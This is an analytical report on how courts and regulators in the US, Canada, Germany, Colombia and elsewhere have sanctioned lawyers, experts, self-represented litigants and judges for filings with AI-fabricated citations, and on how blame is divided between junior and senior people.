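In October 2025, a federal court in Oklahoma graded its penalties similarly in *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*. A lawyer had used ChatGPT, and unverified citations, quotations or legal claims ended up in eleven filings. In a chart of earlier sanctions, Kevins lists fines of $3,000 for the drafter, $2,000 for a referring lawyer who had neither drafted nor signed, and $1,000 for counsel of record and managing partner. Two firms also had to pay a combined $23,423.90 in legal fees.

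The court in *Mattox* set out a framework that both Kevins and Kang later drew on. A judge first asks whether a person checked every authority against a recognised legal source before filing. The judge then considers candour, meaning whether the lawyers promptly disclosed the use of AI and corrected the record, and finally whether supervisors exercised oversight and the firm had safeguards. Under this framework, a firm's lack of a policy counts against it and cannot be used as a defence.

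The framework keeps judges from blaming only the person who typed the prompt, but it does not specify how much weight to give each factor or how to divide a penalty between a careless drafter and an absent supervisor. The Oklahoma court fined the drafter three times the amount of its smallest fine. Kevins applied the same three factors a few months later and fined the junior and the supervisor equally.

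### Signatures and local counsel

Many American courts expect an out-of-state lawyer to work with local counsel, a lawyer who already belongs to that court's bar. Local counsel may contribute little beyond knowledge of local procedure and a signature. Their cases help separate the effect of signing from the effect of drafting, because they often signed filings they had not drafted.

Judges have usually treated a lawyer's signature as enough to hold that lawyer responsible for a filing. Goody was fined $1,000 over a motion she had not seen. A federal court in Florida sanctioned local counsel who had taken no part in the AI-assisted drafting, and Manasco cites that case as a precedent. Kang reports that the *Mattox* court reprimanded local counsel because a familiar name on the docket had given the false filings undeserved legitimacy. This seems a fair basis for holding local counsel responsible,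 since a judge may well read a brief with less suspicion when it carries a local lawyer's name.

Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a more lenient federal order in Delaware. A magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules over a brief containing AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

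The late arrival is a weak excuse on its own, because someone who receives a brief too late to check it can ask for more time or refuse to file it. Goody had received nothing at all. A better reason for leniency is that the lawyer accepted responsibility for an error that began with someone else. The magistrate judge still found a breach, so the order does not free local counsel from the duty to check. The judge treated the finding of fault separately from the decision to punish, as Kang did when he admonished Cervantes without fining her.

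Two lawyers who sign the same document can also receive quite different sanctions. In January 2026 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) considered false citations in papers signed by lead counsel and local counsel. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that one lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a legal services charity, while the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a lesson to its members. Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026) reports that a judge in Kansas fined four lawyers a total of $12,000 for signing papers with fake citations.

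A signature therefore tends to determine whether a lawyer has breached a duty, and the judge then sets the penalty based on the lawyer's conduct. But two lawyers who did not sign were held responsible simply because they had formally taken on the case as counsel of record. Webb did not sign the letter in *Hill*, and the referring lawyer in *Mattox* neither drafted nor signed anything but received the second-largest fine.

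### Candour and repetition

Lawyers who admit the problem quickly usually fare better. Kevins's chart includes two federal cases from late 2025. In Connecticut, a lawyer who promptly admitted the error, took training and cancelled the AI subscription paid $500. In New Jersey, a lawyer who said nothing until the judge demanded an explanation paid $6,000 and had to report the matter to disciplinary bodies in two states. The judges and facts differed, so candour may not explain the whole difference, but Kevins lists it as a consideration in both cases.

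The court in *Johnson* raised the problem on a Friday and the lawyers admitted it the following Monday, but the court still removed three of them from the case. Judge Manasco thought that earlier judges had been too lenient towards lawyers who apologised. Her order makes it difficult to predict a penalty from candour alone, since judges might respond to similar apologies with anything from a small fine to a bar referral.

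Seniority can also outweigh candour, as it seems to have done in *Hill*. Kang praised both lawyers for accepting responsibility, even though Cervantes had given inconsistent accounts and had broken his standing order by not disclosing her use of AI. He fined only Webb, whose explanations he accepted in full.

Lawyers make matters worse when they keep filing false citations after a warning. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California case from May 2025, the court identified two citations it could not verify. The lawyers removed them, said they had verified the rest, and filed a revised version that still contained false authorities. Kevins reports a finding of bad faith and says the court considered the revised version egregious. In New York, an appeals court fined a lawyer $7,500 in January 2026 over 23 false or erroneous cases in numerous filings, some of which appeared after the problem had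 come to light.

The argument that a single false citation is a minor lapse has not helped lawyers much. Webb called his firm's error an isolated event. Kang replied that a pattern of fake citations would be worse, but that this did not excuse one. The argument may be stronger for a supervisor than for the drafter, since even a careful supervisor will occasionally miss something. Webb could not claim careful supervision, because he had not read the letter.

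A judge can also hold an earlier error against a lawyer in a new case. Villani (2026) reports in *Morgan & Morgan Atty Barred From Harvard Suit Over AI Error* that a Massachusetts judge refused in May 2026 to let a Morgan & Morgan lawyer appear in a suit over the theft of donated bodies from Harvard's medical school. The lawyer had signed off on briefs with AI-generated case law in another matter, and the judge said the lawyer had not learned his lesson. Exclusion from a major case may hurt an established lawyer far more than a $1,000 fine.

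### When the firm pays

According to Manasco, the court in *Lacey* ordered the plaintiff's law firms to pay the defendants $31,100 in fees and costs. Kevins's chart lists no fine on any individual lawyer. The order also struck out the faulty papers. The payment compensated the defendants for part of their expense, so its size does not measure how blameworthy anyone was.

Making the firm pay gives the people who control budgets and deadlines a reason to fund proper checking, and the court does not have to work out exactly who pasted what. But the court will probably never know who finally bears the loss, because the firm can absorb the payment, recover it from an insurer, or hold it against the junior at the next pay review.

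Joint liability raises the same difficulty. Law360's *Employment Lawyers, Firms On Hook For Attorney Fees After Fake Citations, Quotes* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Arizona made two lawyers and their firms jointly liable for an opponent's fees after finding at least 16 fake citations and quotations. The opponent can recover the money, but the order does not settle whether the lawyers or their firms ultimately bear the cost. Kang avoided this problem by requiring Webb to pay his fine personally. Kevins set separate amounts for the junior, the supervisor and the firm, which at least shows how she viewed their responsibilities.

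### Do junior lawyers take the blame?

Judges sanctioned supervisors in *Hill*, *Cassata*, *Johnson*, *Wadsworth* and *Mattox*. In *Hill* only the supervisor paid a fine, and in *Johnson* the only associate whose name appeared on the first motion was not sanctioned. These orders do not support the common suspicion that juniors take the blame while senior lawyers escape, at least when judges examine the whole team.

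These cases are informative because a judge looked beyond the person who wrote the document, but that also makes them a poor sample of all AI errors in litigation. When a judge asks only the signatory to explain, the order may not mention a partner who set an impossible deadline or bought an unsuitable tool. If *Hill* is as rare as Bloomberg Law suggests, many supervisors may never have to account for their part. The orders can show that judges are willing to punish senior lawyers, but not how often judges fail to examine a senior lawyer's role.

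Responsibility is clearer for unqualified staff, who cannot sign court papers for a client, so the lawyer who signs usually receives the sanction. In Maryland, a law clerk without a licence used ChatGPT and other tools, and the court referred the supervising lawyer, who admitted that he did not typically read the cases he cited, to a disciplinary body. In Massachusetts, interns drafted papers containing invented cases, and the lawyer paid $2,000. Kevins includes both cases in her chart.

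Responsibility was more divided in a New Mexico case in which a lawyer paid a company to have another lawyer write a brief. The court fined the lawyer who signed it $1,500, ordered training, and required him to report both himself and the drafter to disciplinary bodies. The signer had vouched for the brief to the court and bore the fine, but the drafter still faced possible professional discipline.

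Employers can discipline people whom a court does not sanction. In *Garner v. Kadince*, a 2025 Utah appeals case, an unlicensed law clerk used ChatGPT to help draft a filing that cited a non-existent case. The court ordered the lawyer to pay the opponent's fees, refund the client and pay a further $1,000. The court did not sanction the clerk, who nevertheless lost their job. The firm adopted an AI policy only after the court demanded an explanation, so the clerk had no written guidance that might have prevented the mistake.

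Kiousenterlis also left her firm, one day after sending the letter that two senior lawyers had revised. Kevins wrote that she left voluntarily, and nothing in the decision contradicts this, though the timing makes it hard to see her departure as unrelated. Fleming still represented the firm at the sanctions hearing a month later. She and Fleming were each fined $1,000, but Kiousenterlis had to look for a new job with a published decision against her and little earlier work to offset it.

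Senior lawyers are better protected from such consequences. Webb owned his firm, so no employer could dismiss him. In *Johnson*, a representative of Alabama's attorney general told the court that Lunsford remained the office's counsel of choice. Manasco cited this continuing support as one reason modest fines do little to deter misconduct, and removing Lunsford from the case imposed a consequence that his client had not.

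The suspicion that juniors take the blame is therefore more plausible for job losses than for court sanctions, although two departures are too few to establish a pattern. Firms rarely have to publish how they discipline their lawyers, and a court order would not mention a partner's lost bonus or quiet demotion. These cases do show that a judge can divide a sanction carefully between junior and senior lawyers and still have little influence over who suffers most afterwards.

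| Case | Person who introduced the error | Supervisor | Others involved | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hill v. Workday* | Junior used CoCounsel and signed: admonishment and training | Owner had not read the letter: $1,001 and training | Paralegal asked to check citations: no sanction | No separate sanction |
| *Cassata v. Macrina* | Junior copied a faulty brief and filed it: $1,000; later left the firm | Reviewed the filing but missed the errors: $1,000 | Another senior lawyer helped revise the later letter: no individual sanction | $8,000 in fees |
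| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Partner used ChatGPT: reprimand, removal and bar referral | Practice leader scanned one of two motions: same sanctions | Counsel who drafted and signed: same sanctions. Associate named on one motion: released | Released |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* | Drafter used the firm's AI tool: $3,000 and removal | Had not seen the motion: $1,000 | Local counsel had not seen it either: $1,000 | No fine listed |
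| *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* | Drafter used ChatGPT: $3,000 | Counsel of record and managing partner: $1,000 | Referring lawyer who neither drafted nor signed: $2,000 | $23,423.90 in fees between two firms |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* | No individual fine listed | No individual fine listed | None listed | $31,100 from the plaintiff's firms |
| *Garner v. Kadince* | Unlicensed clerk used ChatGPT: no court sanction; lost the job | Lawyer: $1,000, opponent's fees and a refund to the client | None listed | No separate sanction listed |

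## How courts treat experts, self-represented people, government lawyers and judges

The lawyers in those cases worked mostly in private firms, but judges have found similar errors in papers from self-represented litigants, expert witnesses, government lawyers and other judges. The penalties differ widely between these groups and do not rise steadily with rank.

### Self-represented litigants

Self-represented litigants usually receive a warning or no penalty. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court decisions on AI-generated falsehoods, lists 24 decisions involving self-represented litigants from 4 to 18 November 2025. Courts issued warnings in ten, and Charlotin records no sanction in another ten. Only one litigant was ordered to pay money, and the amount was $100. In the same two weeks, six of the 24 decisions about lawyers included a fine or an order to pay costs. Bloomberg Law's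 *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) likewise found that New York state judges were not imposing large fines on non-lawyers.

Rule 11 also applies to people without lawyers, but it requires only an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances, which include a lack of legal training. Chief Judge Hala Jarbou of the federal court in western Michigan weighed both points in *Lothamer Tax Resolution v. Kimmel*, which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy quotes in *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant*. In August 2025 she warned the defendant, Paul Kimmel, to verify his citations, but his later filings cited dozens of fake or misrepresented cases. When she asked him to explain, he blamed editing mistakes and secondary sources, and included more misleading citations in his response.

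Jarbou fined Kimmel $100 for each of 29 false citations and said she would double the rate if it happened again. She did not need to decide whether he had used AI, and said that inventing the cases himself would have been worse. His $2,900 total was close to the $3,000 that Rudwin Ayala paid in *Wadsworth* for a motion citing eight non-existent cases. Kimmel paid much less per false citation, but he had no law firm or legal career. The main leniency he received was the earlier warning.

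A magistrate judge fined Oscar Brownfield $500 for a first offence after he cited fictitious cases in a motion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). Brownfield was suing an Oklahoma school district that had removed him as a substitute teacher and wrestling coach, and his motion asked the court to sanction the district's lawyers for making false claims. The district sought $7,000 for the time it had spent on the motion. Brownfield had spent $1,800 on a course about hallucinations and ethical AI before he was fined. A district judge refused his request to cancel the fine.

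Judges are lenient with self-represented litigants partly because they want to keep the courts open to people who cannot afford a lawyer. Vera Scanlon, chief magistrate judge of a federal court in New York, has seen these litigants file better pleadings as well as invented cases. A large fine for a first mistake could scare people with good claims away from AI, the only legal help they can afford. But the other side still has to look up every fake case, and leniency is harder to defend after a warning, when the litigant knows what to check.

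Some litigants have lost much more than a few hundred dollars. In *Kruse v. Karlan* (2024), a Missouri court dismissed an appeal because the litigant's brief contained multiple fake citations. The complaint in *Grimmer v. Citibank*, a Minnesota case from November 2025, probably failed for other reasons. Charlotin's entry lists the outcome as dismissal with prejudice, which bars the plaintiff from bringing the same claim again, but the judge declined to pursue Rule 11 sanctions, citing the plaintiff's apology and concerns about proportionality.

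Judges treat self-represented litigants more gently than lawyers because they expect less of people without training. The same reasoning supports a higher duty for senior lawyers. Self-represented litigants would do worse if judges assigned responsibility by control alone, since they usually choose the tool, write the document and sign it, with nobody else to share the blame.

### Expert witnesses

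Courts rarely fine experts for false citations. They are more likely to disregard the expert's evidence, as Judge Laura Provinzino of the federal district court in Minnesota did in *Kohls v. Ellison* in January 2025. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, was defending a state law restricting election deepfakes, and one of his experts was Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. Hancock used GPT-4o to help draft his declaration, which cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

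Provinzino accepted that Hancock had made an innocent mistake, and she praised him and Ellison for admitting it promptly. But she excluded Hancock's declaration and refused to let Ellison file a corrected one. Hancock had signed the original under penalty of perjury, and she wrote that the fake sources "shatter[ed]" his credibility with her. She was troubled that he normally used software to check the references in his academic articles but had not done so for a sworn statement. She kept the declaration of Ellison's other expert, which had no fake sources.

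The refusal to accept Hancock's correction seems harsh, since he stood by his conclusions, nobody disputed his qualifications, and courts often let lawyers replace a faulty brief. One difference is that a judge can read the law and decide whether a badly cited argument is right anyway. A judge is not an expert on misinformation, and so has to place more trust in someone who is.

The court only reminded Ellison's lawyers of their duties, as they had filed the declaration without knowing about the fake sources. Provinzino suggested that a reasonable inquiry may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked its output. The court in *Wadsworth* was stricter with the two lawyers who had not seen their colleague's motion. Lawyers have good reason to rely on an expert's opinions about a specialist subject, but they can check whether an article exists without special expertise.

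An expert can also lose credibility because of a lawyer's mistake. In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, music publishers and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disagreed over how many of Claude's conversation records Anthropic should hand over. Anthropic's expert, Ms Chen, cited a statistics article to support her proposed sample, but the citation gave a false title and authors.

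Ivana Dukanovic, an associate at Latham & Watkins and one of Anthropic's lawyers, took responsibility for a faulty citation in the *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025). She had given Claude a link to the real article and asked it to format the citation. Claude returned the wrong title and authors, and the firm's manual check missed the errors. Dukanovic said that Chen had read the real article and that it supported Chen's evidence.

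Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen considered the problem serious, but less serious than the one in *Kohls* because the article existed and a person had found it. She doubted that a manual check could have missed a completely different title. She struck out the paragraph that relied on the article. She also said the error undermined the credibility of Chen's whole declaration, and she took that into account in her decision. Her order imposed no fine on the lawyers.

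Chen, Anthropic's expert, had argued for a sample with a 25% margin of error, which by the standard formula would have required about one million records. The publishers wanted 5%, which would have required about 26 million. Van Keulen settled on roughly 11.3%, or five million records. Both experts had accepted that anything from 10% to 25% was statistically valid, so she might have chosen the same number without the citation error. Still, she directed part of her criticism at Chen, although Dukanovic had introduced the error.

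A client can also lose an entire case because of false citations in an expert's report. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026) describes *LeDoux v. Outliers*, in which a federal court in Tacoma excluded the plaintiff's expert in August 2026. Without that evidence, the plaintiff could not show enough to go to trial. The court permanently dismissed the claims, a larger loss than the sanctions it had imposed on the plaintiff's lawyer in July. The lawyer had admitted helping to prepare the expert reports with two AI tools that she said she did not understand, and the experts apparently had not verified the citations either.

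heise online's *Court cancels fee* reports that in November 2025 the Darmstadt Regional Court refused to pay a professor of oral and maxillofacial surgery the €2,374.50 he had billed for a medical report. The judges concluded that AI had produced essential parts of the report and that he had not told them. German procedure requires court experts to do the work personally, so undisclosed AI use breached a duty much like a student's promise of authorship, whether or not the report was accurate.

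Some of the judges' evidence of AI use was weak, such as monotonous sentences and repeated file numbers, which people also produce. More persuasive signs included a passage in which the expert named himself as the recipient of the court's order, with his full address, and a half-sentence that looked like a leftover instruction to a chatbot. When the court asked about AI use, he said vaguely that overall responsibility remained with him. He had also apparently not examined the plaintiff, and his report referred to an accident that had not happened. The judges would have cut the bill even without the suspected AI use, because they thought the work justified four hours at most.

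In June 2026, the DIHK, the national body for Germany's chambers of commerce, still listed the decision as open to appeal in its *Handreichung an öffentlich bestellte und vereidigte Sachverständige zur Nutzung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026). The DIHK tells experts to use AI only for minor tasks and to disclose the tool, the date, the prompt and their own checks. It warns that experts who use AI substantially without disclosing it could lose their fee and face fines or legal liability.

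How severe these consequences are compared with a lawyer's fine depends on how the expert earns a living. The Darmstadt fee was about as large as many American fines, but losing payment for a few hours' work is easier to bear than paying a penalty from savings. Hancock charged $600 an hour, according to Government Technology, so a $3,000 fine would have equalled five hours of his work. A published finding that a judge could not trust him may do more damage, because opposing lawyers can raise it whenever he testifies. That could be worse than any fine in the previous section for someone who testifies for a living, while a professor with a university salary can more easily stop testifying.

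### Government lawyers

Rudy Renfer had practised law for 30 years, 17 of them representing the federal government in the US attorney's office for eastern North Carolina. In December 2025 he filed a brief defending a change to the medicines covered by the military's health programme. The brief attributed invented quotations to real cases and misdescribed what they had decided.

In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina described how slow Renfer was to admit using AI. He first called the errors clerical and said he had accidentally filed an unfinished draft. At a hearing in March 2026, he read out an apology that did not mention AI. He admitted using it only when Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers went through the false passages with him. Renfer said he had saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI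 to catch up. The judge did not believe him, because Renfer had filed the brief a week before it was due.

In April 2026 Numbers publicly reprimanded Renfer, finding that he had knowingly submitted false material. Numbers called the misconduct "particularly odious" because Renfer held a position of immense trust and power. He supported this by quoting a 1940 speech by Robert Jackson about federal prosecutors' power over people's lives and liberty, which is only loosely relevant to a dispute over prescription coverage. A better reason to expect more of government lawyers is that they act for the public, and judges may be slower to suspect them of inventing cases.

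Numbers treated Renfer's position as a reason for a heavier sanction, but he imposed no fine. He reasoned that losing his job had cost Renfer far more than the usual fines of a few thousand dollars. Renfer had said at the hearing that he was leaving the job, and news reports Numbers cites say the Justice Department fired him the next day. The department's ethics office was also investigating him, and the press had covered the case widely.

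The order took no action against Renfer's superiors. Renfer testified that the head of the office's civil division had approved his misleading explanation. Judge Numbers did not accept this, reasoning that someone who had avoided telling the court about AI might not have told his manager either. He added that Renfer would have been responsible even if the explanation had been approved, because Renfer drafted and filed it. The US attorney sent his staff a memo telling them to check every quotation themselves and required every lawyer in the office to take two ethics courses.

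Candour seems to have mattered more than holding a public post. Judge Numbers contrasted Renfer with an assistant federal public defender in the same district, whose sentencing memorandum also cited invented cases. She told the court on her own initiative, and it let her file a corrected version. Her job was also publicly funded, although she represented defendants rather than the government.

State prosecutors have also faced sanctions, including one who led his office. Newser's *Judge Blasts DA Over AI 'Hallucinations' in Filing* (2026) reports that a Wisconsin judge sanctioned Xavier Solis, the Kenosha County district attorney, and threw out a filing that relied on undisclosed AI and false citations.

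Reuters' *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026) reports that the state's supreme court barred Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, from appearing before it for six months and ordered further training. Her misuse of AI had led to false citations in a trial court's order denying a murder defendant a new trial. Leslie's conduct was serious because someone's liberty was at stake, but a judge had also missed the false citations when issuing the order.

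### Two federal judges and their staff

In 2025, two American federal judges issued error-filled orders that their staff had prepared with AI, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members led to error-riddled opinions*. On 30 June, Julien Xavier Neals in New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix. His opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained made-up quotations, some attributed to the defendants. On 20 July, Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked parts of a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named the wrong parties and referred to allegations and sworn statements that did not exist.

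Lawyers in each case pointed out the errors. Neals withdrew his opinion, and Wingate replaced his order with a corrected one. When Mississippi's attorney general asked what had happened, Wingate replied, "No further explanation is warranted." Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* notes that Wingate had been a judge for 40 years and that Neals had joined the federal bench in 2021.

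Both judges explained the errors in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* quotes their replies. Neals said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against his rules. Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draw together information from the case file. Both said an early draft had gone onto the public record before the usual review.

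Both judges then changed how their chambers worked. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* says Wingate now requires a second independent review of every draft, with printed copies of all cited cases attached. Neals put in writing his existing ban on drafting with AI and added several levels of review. Wingate's rule is the better safeguard against this kind of error because someone has to find each case to print it, and a ban had already failed in Neals's chambers.

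Neals also wrote that the intern's law school had contacted him to say the student had broken its strict policy on AI. The intern, probably the least senior person in either chambers, therefore had to answer to a school that could fairly easily impose a penalty. Neither judge publicly named the staff member involved.

Grassley answered the judges in a speech published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. He thought the intern's and clerk's roles helped explain the errors but did not excuse them, because judges put their names on orders just as lawyers do on filings, and a lawyer cannot blame a paralegal or junior associate for a bad brief. He added that a magistrate judge, in a case assigned to one of the two judges, had publicly criticised a lawyer for using AI in a brief.

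An Oregon case supports his comparison with lawyers. A lawyer there told an appeals court that his law clerk had used an unreliable search engine. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes the court as saying that the lawyer's office had a clear policy against using AI for legal documents, much like the one in Neals's chambers. Law & Crime reports that the presiding judge was unconvinced and reminded the lawyer that his name was on the brief.

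The judges' other explanation, that an unfinished draft had been released by mistake, would not have helped a lawyer much either. Renfer gave Numbers the same explanation, and Numbers put him under oath, compared his account with the filing deadline and rejected it. The judges' accounts may well be true, but the judges gave them in letters and nobody cross-examined them. Their explanation also raises a separate problem, because an order should not go out in a judge's name before the judge has approved it.

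### Appeal, correction and conduct bodies

Judges can still be held responsible for errors. A litigant can ask the judge to correct an order or can appeal to a higher court, and anyone can complain to a body that oversees judicial conduct. A good reason to prefer these routes to fines is that judges who worried about paying for mistakes in their decisions might favour the party most likely to take action against them. But protecting judicial independence is a weak reason to let a judge refuse to explain how false material entered an order, since an explanation need not affect who wins.

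The errors in Neals's and Wingate's orders were corrected quickly because the parties had capable lawyers who read the orders closely. Grassley worried that the truth might never have come out if the orders had affected a poor or self-represented litigant. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, which Charlotin quotes, a Connecticut judge made a similar point about a lawyer's false citations, noting that the opponent had no lawyer to warn the court. An error in a judge's order is more dangerous than one in a lawyer's filing because the order takes effect unless someone challenges it.

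An appeal can protect the litigant without imposing anything on the judge. *STC17832-2025* (2025), a ruling by Colombia's supreme court, the Corte Suprema de Justicia, set aside a decision by an appeals tribunal in Sincelejo. The tribunal had ended Irma Chadid's attempt to collect a court-ordered payment, on the ground that the case had been inactive for two years. It relied on quotations from two real supreme court rulings, but neither ruling contained the quoted words.

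The supreme court gave the tribunal 48 hours to decide again and ordered the judiciary's governing council and training school to circulate the ruling. It did not expressly find that the tribunal had used AI, but it quoted an earlier decision of Colombia's constitutional court, which said that judges who put unchecked AI text into their decisions fail in their duty to give reasons. The supreme court ordered no discipline, though the judges had to redo their work. Chadid got another chance to win her case but had to go through further litigation.

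The same court has been tougher on a lawyer. El Cronista reports that in 2026 it sanctioned him for ten false references, some of which he had added after the court asked him to correct his filing. Because he repeated the error, his case is worse than the tribunal's single decision. El Cronista also describes another case involving judges, in which a draft conviction that showed signs of AI use and included an 18-year prison sentence appeared in a court's digital file before the trial had ended. The supreme court again responded by protecting the defendant's right to a fair trial.

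Conduct bodies could fill this gap, but seem unlikely to do so for US federal judges. Christina Frohock, a law professor, told Law360 before the two judges admitted the use of AI that Rule 11 has no equivalent for judges, and she called their code of conduct "largely aspirational". Bruce Green, another law professor, argued that issuing an opinion with non-existent cases breaches the duty to work competently and diligently, whatever the cause. But he thought a federal judge was highly unlikely to be punished for one such error and that public embarrassment was enough. No disciplinary body appears to have sanctioned Neals or Wingate by December 2026.

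The federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 makes judges and staff accountable for work they do with AI. But the office that administers those courts told Senator Grassley that it did not systematically track official action over suspected AI use in court filings. Without such a record, it would be hard to know whether a judge's error was the first.

Green expected state judges to face a greater risk, because many states have bodies that discipline them. But a state appeals court may still penalise only the lawyer, as one did in California. The Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026) reports that a San Diego court commissioner approved an order containing fabricated cases in a dispute over custody of a dog. The commissioner had become a judge by the time the appeals court ruled. The court imposed a $5,000 fine on the lawyer who had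 repeatedly cited the cases, and warned judges to verify authorities before signing orders.

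## Decisions by professional regulators

A professional regulator decides whether someone is fit to keep practising, and on what terms, so it considers their honesty, their record and whether they are likely to repeat the error, as well as the error itself. A court that finds a false citation only has to deal with that filing. It can reject the document, fine the lawyer and make them pay for the time they wasted.

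The same error can therefore lead to two very different penalties. In March 2025 Sepideh Ardestani, a California lawyer, filed a motion in a lawsuit about pay. Most of its citations were wrong, and two of the cited cases did not exist. She blamed handwritten notes, which she never produced. A federal court fined her $1,500. In 2026 she also reached a settlement with the State Bar, which regulates California's lawyers. In that settlement, the State Bar Court of California's *In the Matter of Sepideh Ardestani*, both sides agreed to recommend a 30-day suspension, a year's probation, an ethics exam and ten hours of training. The settlement treats filing the motion without checking its citations as gross negligence, which is enough to breach California's competence rule.

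### From complaint to penalty

Regulators learn of AI errors from judges, opponents and sometimes the lawyers themselves. The Daily Journal notes that California lawyers must report any court sanction of more than $1,000 to the State Bar. This rule may be why Judge Kang set Webb's fine in *Hill* at $1,001.

Most cases do not lead to a referral. By mid-January 2026 Charlotin's database held 806 cases, and a Daily Journal writer counted 312 that involved lawyers. Only 70 had led to a referral. American courts were still unsure in April how aggressively to pursue formal discipline, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *'Figuring Out How to Deal With This'* (2026). In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator*.

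After a complaint, the regulator investigates. It may then drop the matter, settle with the lawyer or bring charges before a tribunal. The tribunal decides whether the regulator has proved the facts it alleges, whether those facts are serious enough to count as misconduct, and what the penalty should be.

An investigation can uncover facts that a judge missed. Jisuh Lee, a Toronto lawyer who worked alone, used ChatGPT to write a legal argument that cited three non-existent cases. She told the judge, Frederick Myers, that she had not used it, and later that a law student had. Myers accepted her apology. The Law Society of Ontario then asked her to name the staff responsible (Thiele, 2026, *Lawyer receives 6-month suspension for misuse of artificial intelligence*). Lee refused until the Law Society reminded her that she had to answer, then admitted she had done it all herself. She had not employed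 a law student since the previous summer.

Lee blamed a junior who did not exist, and a judge believed her. In July 2026 the Law Society Tribunal suspended her for six months and ordered her to pay the Law Society $10,000. She also faces contempt proceedings.

A month earlier, the same tribunal had ordered another Ontario lawyer, Shahryar Mazaheri, to pay $31,150, though not as a penalty for misconduct. It had suspended him in 2024 over alleged mortgage fraud, and he represented himself in two motions, one to lift the suspension and one to exclude the regulator's evidence. He used the chatbot Grok to write his papers, which cited tribunal decisions that did not exist, and he lost both motions.

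The tribunal ordered Mazaheri to pay the Law Society's full costs, much as a court might. *Ontario lawyer ordered to pay $31,150 after submitting AI-fabricated case law* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the tribunal made no finding of misconduct and left that question to a separate case. Mazaheri said he had relied on AI because he could not retain a lawyer, which the panel called "a non-explanation". According to a Canadian tracker quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026), the order is the country's largest costs order over AI-fabricated cases. The Law Society Tribunal lists a notice of appeal from July 2026 but does not specify which order he is appealing.

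One regulator's penalty can also lead to another's, because a lawyer may need permission from several bodies to practise. Under reciprocal discipline, a second body usually copies the first one's penalty without trying the case again. The US Patent and Trademark Office publicly reprimanded Anthony Matos in March 2025 over a trademark brief that relied on non-existent, misquoted or irrelevant case law. He had found the cases through blog posts and articles and had not read them. He denied using AI for legal research, so AI may not have caused the errors, but the office still required him to take a course on generative AI. New York's Appellate Division, First Department, then censured him in *Matter of Matos* (2025). Censure is a formal public rebuke, and it let him keep practising.

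Reciprocal discipline has heavier consequences for a lawyer when the first penalty is a suspension. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended two California immigration lawyers for six months. They had admitted not vetting citations used by unlicensed brief writers, according to Varona (2026) in *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*. The court's six-month suspension of Mike Singh Sethi dates from the same day. Mullane (2026), in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, extended it to the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security. Sethi disputed the Ninth Circuit's finding that he had knowingly misled it, but the regulations create a presumption that the second penalty should follow the first.

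### How experience affects the penalty

The ABA's standards for lawyer sanctions, which many American states use as guidance, treat substantial experience as a reason for a heavier penalty and inexperience as a reason for a lighter one. In several decisions about false citations, experience has helped the lawyer instead.

Ardestani's lack of candour and the court time she had wasted counted against her. The mitigating factors were more than 14 years without discipline, which California treats as significant, nine character letters (six from lawyers who had known her for decades), her early settlement, and the strain of caring for her seriously ill father. A long clean record is reasonable evidence that someone will not repeat a mistake, but a first-year lawyer who made the same mistake could not offer one, or letters from lawyers who had known them for decades.

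Law Times' *‘Out of character’* reports that the tribunal treated Lee's 30-year record, inexperience with ChatGPT, remorse and unpaid work for the client as mitigating factors. In *Cassata*, by contrast, Judge Kevins held technical ignorance against the supervisor, Fleming. Lee had nobody to supervise, which may justify some of the difference, but a lawyer with 30 years' experience should know to read a case before citing it, whatever tool they used to find it.

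Matos cited his inexperience, though he had been a lawyer for almost seven years when he filed his brief. The Appellate Division, First Department, noted this argument but did not discuss it when choosing a penalty, because it generally defers to the penalty the first regulator chose.

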